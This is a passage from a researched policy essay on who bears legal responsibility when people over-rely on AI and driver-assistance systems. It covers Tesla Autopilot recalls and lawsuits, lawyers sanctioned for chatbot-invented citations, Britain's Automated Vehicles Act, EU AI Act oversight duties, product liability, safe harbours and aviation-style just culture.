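In December 2023 Tesla recalled over two million cars to address these findings. The recall was a software update that made alerts more prominent and suspended drivers from Autopilot's steering feature if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. One of the plaintiffs' experts in the Key Largo case thought the update would "probably" have prevented that crash, because McGee would have lost the use of Autopilot after his lockouts. Tesla still did not limit Autopilot to the roads it was designed for.

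NHTSA later opened an investigation into whether the recall was adequate, and noted 20 crashes since the update. This number alone is weak evidence that the update failed, because it doesn't account for how far people drove or how many crashes there would have been without the update. NHTSA has since escalated a separate investigation, covering 3.2 million vehicles, into how Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility.

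The NTSB investigates crashes but can only recommend changes. Its 2026 report on Ford's BlueCruise found weaknesses in the camera that monitors the driver, as well as over-reliance by drivers. Any fix to the camera depends on Ford and NHTSA. Companies can leave the NTSB's recommendations unanswered, as Tesla did with those from 2017.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has more power over marketing because it licenses car dealers. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading. It threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days, which would have cost the company far more than a typical fine. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using the name in its California marketing.

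Buyers are also suing Tesla in a class action, claiming that its marketing exaggerated what its "self-driving" cars could do. Tesla has asked a federal appeals court to decertify the class, arguing that there is no proof that every buyer saw the statement in question, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

### Makers of chatbots and legal research tools

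A lawyer fined for citing an invented case would find it hard to recover the money from the chatbot's maker. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for example, require users to check outputs before relying on them and cap OpenAI's liability at $100 or the user's last twelve months of fees, whichever is higher. For a lawyer paying $20 a month, the cap would be $240, less than a tenth of the median American sanction. Courts don't enforce every such clause, but a lawyer would struggle to argue that she didn't understand the contract.

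The lawyer's client never agreed to those terms and, like the Key Largo victims, did nothing careless. But negligence law often doesn't cover purely financial losses between strangers. Bloom also dismissed the Key Largo victims' claim of negligent misrepresentation because they had never relied on anything Tesla told them. A client who never saw the chatbot's answer could have the same problem. Suing the lawyer is usually much easier, because the lawyer owes the client a duty of care and probably has insurance.

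Warnings may also protect chatbot makers better than they protected Tesla, since a chatbot maker can put them right next to the answer. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe it, and the judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings to users about such errors. In the Key Largo case, Bloom let the jury decide whether Tesla's warnings were too hard to find in the car's electronic manual.

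Legal research companies sell tools that link their answers to real cases, but the punishment of lawyers did not prompt them to start. Casetext launched an assistant that drew on its own legal database in March 2023, three months before the decision in *Mata v. Avianca*. Its developers could already see that lawyers would not want invented cases. Publicity about sanctions probably increased demand for such tools, though nobody can say by how much.

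### Did punishing users play any part?

Uber went back to using two people in each test car when it resumed testing in December 2018, almost two years before Rafaela Vasquez was indicted. It had sold its self-driving business by the time she pleaded guilty in 2023, so her conviction can't have made Uber's cars safer, although it could have influenced other companies.

Tesla is a less certain case because a judge sentenced Kevin Aziz Riad in June 2023, six months before the recall. But Tesla issued the recall in response to NHTSA's findings about many crashes, and the NTSB had asked for better driver monitoring years before he was charged. Tesla changed its marketing after a threat to its licence. The convictions may have added some bad publicity, but there is no good evidence that they caused either change.

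Such evidence would be hard to find even if the effect were real. A terrible crash can lead to both a prosecution and a redesign, so the two will often occur together even if neither affects the other. Only one of the two BlueCruise crashes seems to have led to charges, but both involved the same company and the same NTSB report, so if Ford improves BlueCruise, we can't tell whether the prosecution contributed.

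There is a little more evidence that blaming users helps developers. The jury assigned McGee 67% of the blame, which reduced the damages Tesla owed by $86 million, and prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. However, Polk might have declined to charge Uber even if Vasquez had been watching the road, and the jury was judging what McGee did, not deciding to punish him.

A convincing study would need to compare what developers paid and changed after dozens of similar crashes, including some where the driver was charged and some where the driver wasn't. Secret settlements would hide much of that information.

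## Rules that would divide responsibility differently

Legislators can settle part of the question of blame before anyone gets hurt, instead of leaving it all to prosecutors and juries afterward. Britain has promised immunity to some users of self-driving cars, while the EU has written duties for deployers and made some developers easier to sue. Aviation has a much older practice of not punishing people who report honest mistakes. These rules differ in how much reason they give users to check the machine and developers to improve it.

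### Immunity in the driving seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers cars that the government has authorised as self-driving, so nobody needs to watch the road. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), she commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light and kills a cyclist, a court can't convict her of dangerous or careless driving.

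Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company answers for the driving instead of the driver. Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which can face fines, orders to fix problems and the loss of its authorisation. The company can also commit a crime by misleading the regulator or withholding safety information. These offences address gaps left by existing ones such as corporate manslaughter, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024). Under a 2018 Act, the car's insurer pays the victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

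The user-in-charge doesn't have to check the car's driving, but she still has to be awake, sober and in the driving seat. She may watch something on the car's built-in screen but may not use her phone. She also has to check the car before it drives itself. She commits an offence if she switches the feature on when a careful user would have seen that the car's condition made it dangerous, and if somebody dies as a result, she can go to prison for life.

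Her immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls or a car that she leaves parked illegally. She also loses it if she tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it isn't authorised to. Moving to the passenger seat is a separate offence if nobody else is in a position to take control, so the Chinese driver who slept there would have broken British law even in an authorised car.

The most important exception concerns handovers. When the car meets something it can't deal with, such as the end of a motorway, it issues a "transition demand" for her to take over within a set time. If she doesn't, she is responsible for what the car does after that. The Act leaves the length of this period to later rules. A UN regulation on lane-keeping systems requires at least ten seconds, during which a car at 70 miles per hour travels about 1,000 feet. The government's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated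 Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, describes this minimum as a de facto international benchmark.

This exception could put the user back in the moral crumple zone. Someone who has been watching a film for an hour may need most of those ten seconds to work out what is happening, which is why Giannini and Kwik object to handover duties. The Act also requires the user to prove that the period had not run out, probably using data that the company holds.

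The Act answers much of this. The car must cope safely if nobody takes over, for example by stopping. If it fails to, she keeps her immunity. She only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The Act also protects her if the car hands over control in an emergency that a careful driver could not have escaped. But a lot still depends on how well the handover works, and the draft safety principles in the government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* leave that to other rules.

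None of this would have helped George McGee in Key Largo, because his car only assisted him. For such drivers, the Act tries to prevent over-reliance by restricting what companies can say. From 7 January 2027, they may not use words such as "self-driving" or "autonomous" to market a car in Britain as a whole unless the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). That seems to rule out the name "Full Self-Driving" for a car that needs supervision. "Autopilot" is not one of the restricted words, but the Act more broadly makes it an offence to confuse buyers about what a car can do.

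The immunity is not yet in force. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), CMS expects the Act to take full effect in the second half of 2027.

### A shield for everyone who uses AI

Pearson, in *Whodunit?*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, proposes a much broader "negligence shield". Nobody could sue or prosecute the user of any AI system for harm it caused unless she was at least reckless, which for Pearson means that the possibility of harm crossed her mind and she ignored it. The developer, or the company that brought the system to market, would be liable instead. The shield would fail if the user:

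- had technical expertise in AI;
- had already seen the same model do something similar while she was using it, or should have known that it had; or
- deliberately used a model that was obviously designed to be dangerous.

The shield would change civil law more than criminal law, since the *Model Penal Code* already requires recklessness for most crimes. It would protect Dr Brown, the new doctor who accepted a tenfold overdose of morphine, even from a civil claim. Pearson finds some support in *United States v. Cohen*, in which a federal judge imposed no sanctions over cases that Google's Bard chatbot had invented. The judge thought the lawyer was "perhaps even grossly negligent" but had believed in good faith that the cases came from a reputable source.

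Pearson argues that ordinary users can't understand AI well enough to know which requests are risky, so fear of liability would put them off many harmless uses. A developer sees the same mistakes across thousands of users and can block them more precisely. This argument is convincing when a user has no way to check the output, but much less so for the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, whom Pearson uses as an opening example, because he didn't need to understand neural networks to look up a case.

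The shield might also disappear quickly. Pearson suggests that developers could defeat it by making every new user take a tutorial, since users would then know about the system's weaknesses. If courts accepted this, nearly every developer would do it, and a short video would be enough to make users liable again. Pearson replies that tutorials would make users more careful and force companies to think about what they are selling. Tutorials might well help someone who has never heard that chatbots invent cases. But the doctors in Pakistan followed wrong advice after 20 hours of training, so a short tutorial is a poor reason to move liability back to users.

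The proposal makes more sense for private users than for professionals. Pearson imagines a pensioner with a small blog who unknowingly publishes a defamatory story that an AI system made up. She has no training, no clients and no licence, and the developer is much better placed to prevent the mistake. The British Act is more cautious than Pearson's shield because it protects the user only after the government has decided that nobody needs to supervise the machine.

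### Duties on employers and supervisors

Many users can't check AI output properly because of how someone else has organised their work. In *Ayinde*, the High Court told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical and effective measures to make sure that lawyers understand their duties when they use AI. It said guidance alone was not enough, and that in future cases it would ask whether these leaders had met their responsibilities. Managing partners therefore have a reason to act, as senior managers in British banks do, but the court didn't say which measures would be enough.

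The EU's AI Act sets specific duties for "high-risk" systems, which include credit-scoring software and many medical devices. Suppose a hospital buys such a system to read scans. Article 14 requires the developer to design it so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its results and stop it. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Those logs could help investigators find out what the radiologist saw.

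These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026). The duties for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. FEDIL (2026), a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed obligations. Developers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

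Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only postpones the problem. A more worrying possibility for users is that oversight duties create records that make them easier to scapegoat. A hospital could name a radiologist as the overseer, send her on a course about automation bias, and use her certificate as evidence against her when she misses a tumour. The experiments suggest that knowing about the bias doesn't prevent it.

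Article 26 requires hospitals to support the people who oversee AI, so a certificate alone is not enough. A hospital that expects a radiologist to sign off two hundred scans in an hour will struggle to show that it gave her that support. If regulators enforce this requirement, the hospital has a reason to give her more time, and she can cite its breach if someone blames her. The developer has a reason to make errors easier to catch, since it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules. But "support" is vague, and regulators could easily accept paperwork as proof of it.

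The Act will do little about invented citations, because its high-risk list includes AI that helps judges research the law but not a chatbot that a lawyer uses to prepare a case.

### Stronger claims against developers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until then to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a patient injured by defective diagnostic software can claim from the developer without proving that anyone there was careless. If the software is too complex for her to prove the defect, a court can presume it once she shows that it is likely. A court can also order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses, which would be useful in a dispute like the one over Tesla's crash data.

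The Directive also bars a developer from paying a victim less because a user was careless. If defective software and a careless radiologist together harm a patient, the developer owes the patient the full amount, though it may be able to recover part of it from the radiologist or her hospital. In the Key Largo case, by contrast, Tesla owed compensation only for its own share of the fault. The Directive lets courts reduce damages when the victim was at fault, so a driver who hurts only himself by over-relying on his car could lose some or all of his claim.

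Warnings will also protect developers less. The Directive's preamble says a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and that developers should allow for foreseeable misuse, such as misuse caused by a lapse in concentration. That comes close to saying that a product can be defective because it invites over-reliance.

But a wrong output doesn't prove a defect. Courts must ask how much safety people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect an AI scan reader to be right every time. If it misses one tumour in 1,000 while good radiologists miss five, a court might well find that it isn't defective, and the patient would then have to show that somebody was negligent. The Directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it won't help a client whose adviser passed on bad investment advice from an AI system.

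The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to prove that someone's negligence had led to an AI system's harmful output. It would have covered financial losses and claims against deployers as well as developers. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims who can't use the Product Liability Directive must rely on each country's ordinary rules on fault.

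England has not passed a new law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers, published the final version of its statement on existing law in July 2026. The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only civil claims for harm that nobody caused deliberately. It doesn't bind judges, but they have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on other technologies, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026).

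The statement leaves much of the risk with users. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026) summarises its view that a careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, as is the developer of a narrowly targeted application, such as a tool for reading scans. The company behind a general-purpose model usually isn't liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough. Strict liability for defective products probably doesn't apply to pure software in England, though the Law Commission plans to review this.

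A patient harmed by cloud-based scan-reading software could therefore have a much easier claim against the developer in Germany than in England. She might not need that claim in England, because a hospital there can't delegate its duty to treat her safely. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final statement concludes that the hospital would probably have to pay even if it had used the AI carefully. This gives hospitals a reason to choose better software and ask developers for guarantees.

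The statement's draft, as described by Robolawyer (2026), suggested that an application developer may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard for users to detect and harmful. This idea fits over-reliance well, and it would make developers more exposed to liability the harder their errors were to catch. The draft also noted that judges may treat a victim's evidence more generously if the defendant should have kept records and didn't.

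The final version is less reassuring for professionals, who can be negligent for failing to check AI outputs and also for not using AI when a competent colleague would have. A radiologist may therefore have to use a system that she can't fully verify.

The main objection to making developers pay is that users will stop checking, as they do in the model by De Chiara and colleagues. This would be a serious problem if the developer's liability replaced the user's, but the Directive leaves the radiologist liable for her own negligence, and her licensing body can still discipline her. She has less to fear only if patients sue the developer instead of her because it is an easier target.

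### Protection for users who check

Another way to keep users checking the AI's output is to protect those who can prove they did. In the 1990s, Maine let doctors in a few specialties defend against malpractice claims by showing they had followed approved guidelines. A similar "safe harbour" for AI might protect a radiologist who recorded her own reading before she saw the software's, or a lawyer who opened every case she cited and saved a copy.

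The law could limit this protection to prosecution and professional discipline. A radiologist who followed the procedure would not be punished, but the patient could still claim compensation from the hospital.

A safe harbour protects people who record a check, even if they did it carelessly. A radiologist could type "no abnormality" after looking at a scan for four seconds and then open the software's result. Hospitals might also choose whichever procedure is quickest to document. A licensing body, rather than the employer or the developer, should therefore approve the procedure, and there should be some evidence that it catches errors.

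Airports get such evidence from scanners that insert false images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to test whether the screeners notice. A hospital could similarly plant a wrong result in one of every 100 scans and correct it as soon as the radiologist had signed off. At 50 scans a day, she would meet a planted error every two days on average, instead of waiting about four weeks for a real one, so she would have a good reason to stay alert. In a year of 12,500 scans she would see about 125 planted errors, enough to tell whether she catches 80% or 40% of them.

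Even a well-designed safe harbour gives the developer no reason to improve the software. If a careful radiologist is immune and nobody can sue the software company, the victim or the hospital bears the whole loss. The safe harbour needs to be paired with a rule that makes the developer pay for errors that get past a proper check, such as the conditional liability De Chiara and colleagues propose. This combination is no longer effective once the AI is so accurate that people stop checking.

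### Just culture

Aviation rules protect people who report their mistakes. EU law defines a "just culture" as one in which front-line staff aren't punished for actions that fit their experience and training, but "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated". In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents.

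International standards also keep accident investigations separate from blame. Britain has copied this for authorised self-driving cars through the 2024 Act, which creates inspectors whose job is to find out how to prevent crashes. In the Department for Transport's example, an inspector may report that a driver didn't brake until five metres before the collision, but it isn't the inspector's job to say whether the driver was to blame. The regulator that punishes companies works separately from the inspectors.

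Under just culture, a radiologist who studied a difficult scan but missed a tumour because she wrongly deferred to AI software would report the error and keep her job. A radiologist who missed the same tumour because she signed off two hundred scans without opening them would face discipline, even if *Rose* protected her from a manslaughter conviction in England.

Some victims' families will see just culture as professionals protecting each other. They may also doubt that medicine can copy aviation, since a careless pilot risks her own life while a careless radiologist doesn't. Just culture should not take away families' right to an explanation and compensation, and it doesn't rule out a criminal case for recklessness. Punishing fewer people makes the next patient less likely to face the same error, because people who expect punishment have a reason to hide what went wrong, as Jisuh Lee did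 in *Ko v. Li*.

Error reports could also put pressure on developers without a lawsuit. A national database could show buyers which products fail most often, even if each hospital sees only a few errors. This works only if somebody publishes the results by product and adjusts them for how often people use each one. Otherwise, a product could look worse than others because its users report errors more honestly.

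### Who would still check, and who would still improve?

| Rule | Does the user have reason to check? | Does the developer have reason to improve? |
|---|---|---|
| British immunity for self-driving cars | Not while the car drives, except to respond to a handover | Yes, because it could lose its authorisation |
| Pearson's shield | Very little, unless she knows AI or has seen the error before | Yes, unless a tutorial is enough to end its liability |
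| EU oversight duties | Yes, and her employer must make checking possible | Some, mainly to make errors easier to catch |
| EU product liability | Yes, if victims still sue her too | Yes for injuries, but not for financial losses |
| English law, according to the taskforce | Yes | Yes for specialised tools, but much less for general-purpose models |
| Safe harbour for checking | Yes, though perhaps only to complete the record | No, unless the developer pays for what she misses |
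| Just culture | Some, because recklessness still has consequences | Some, if buyers can see the reports |

A rule can be sound even if it gives people no reason to check the AI. British law gives the user-in-charge no reason to watch the road because the government may authorise a car only if it can drive safely without her watching. But the lack of a reason to check is a serious fault in Pearson's shield, which would also cover people who could have found the error in a minute.

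Some of the rules work better together. Product liability gives developers a reason to improve but may make users a little less careful, and a safe harbour could correct that. Oversight duties would make the safe harbour fairer, because a radiologist can follow a checking procedure only if the hospital gives her time for it. Pearson's shield is harder to combine with a safe harbour, because a user who is already immune gains almost nothing by recording her checks.

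These reforms would help people with physical injuries most. Suppose a client in Paris loses a lawsuit and a lot of money because her lawyer cited a case that a chatbot invented. The EU's oversight duties don't cover the chatbot, the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover her financial loss, and the Commission has dropped the proposal that might have helped her. She can still sue her lawyer, who therefore has a strong reason to check citations in future, but the chatbot's maker would probably pay nothing.
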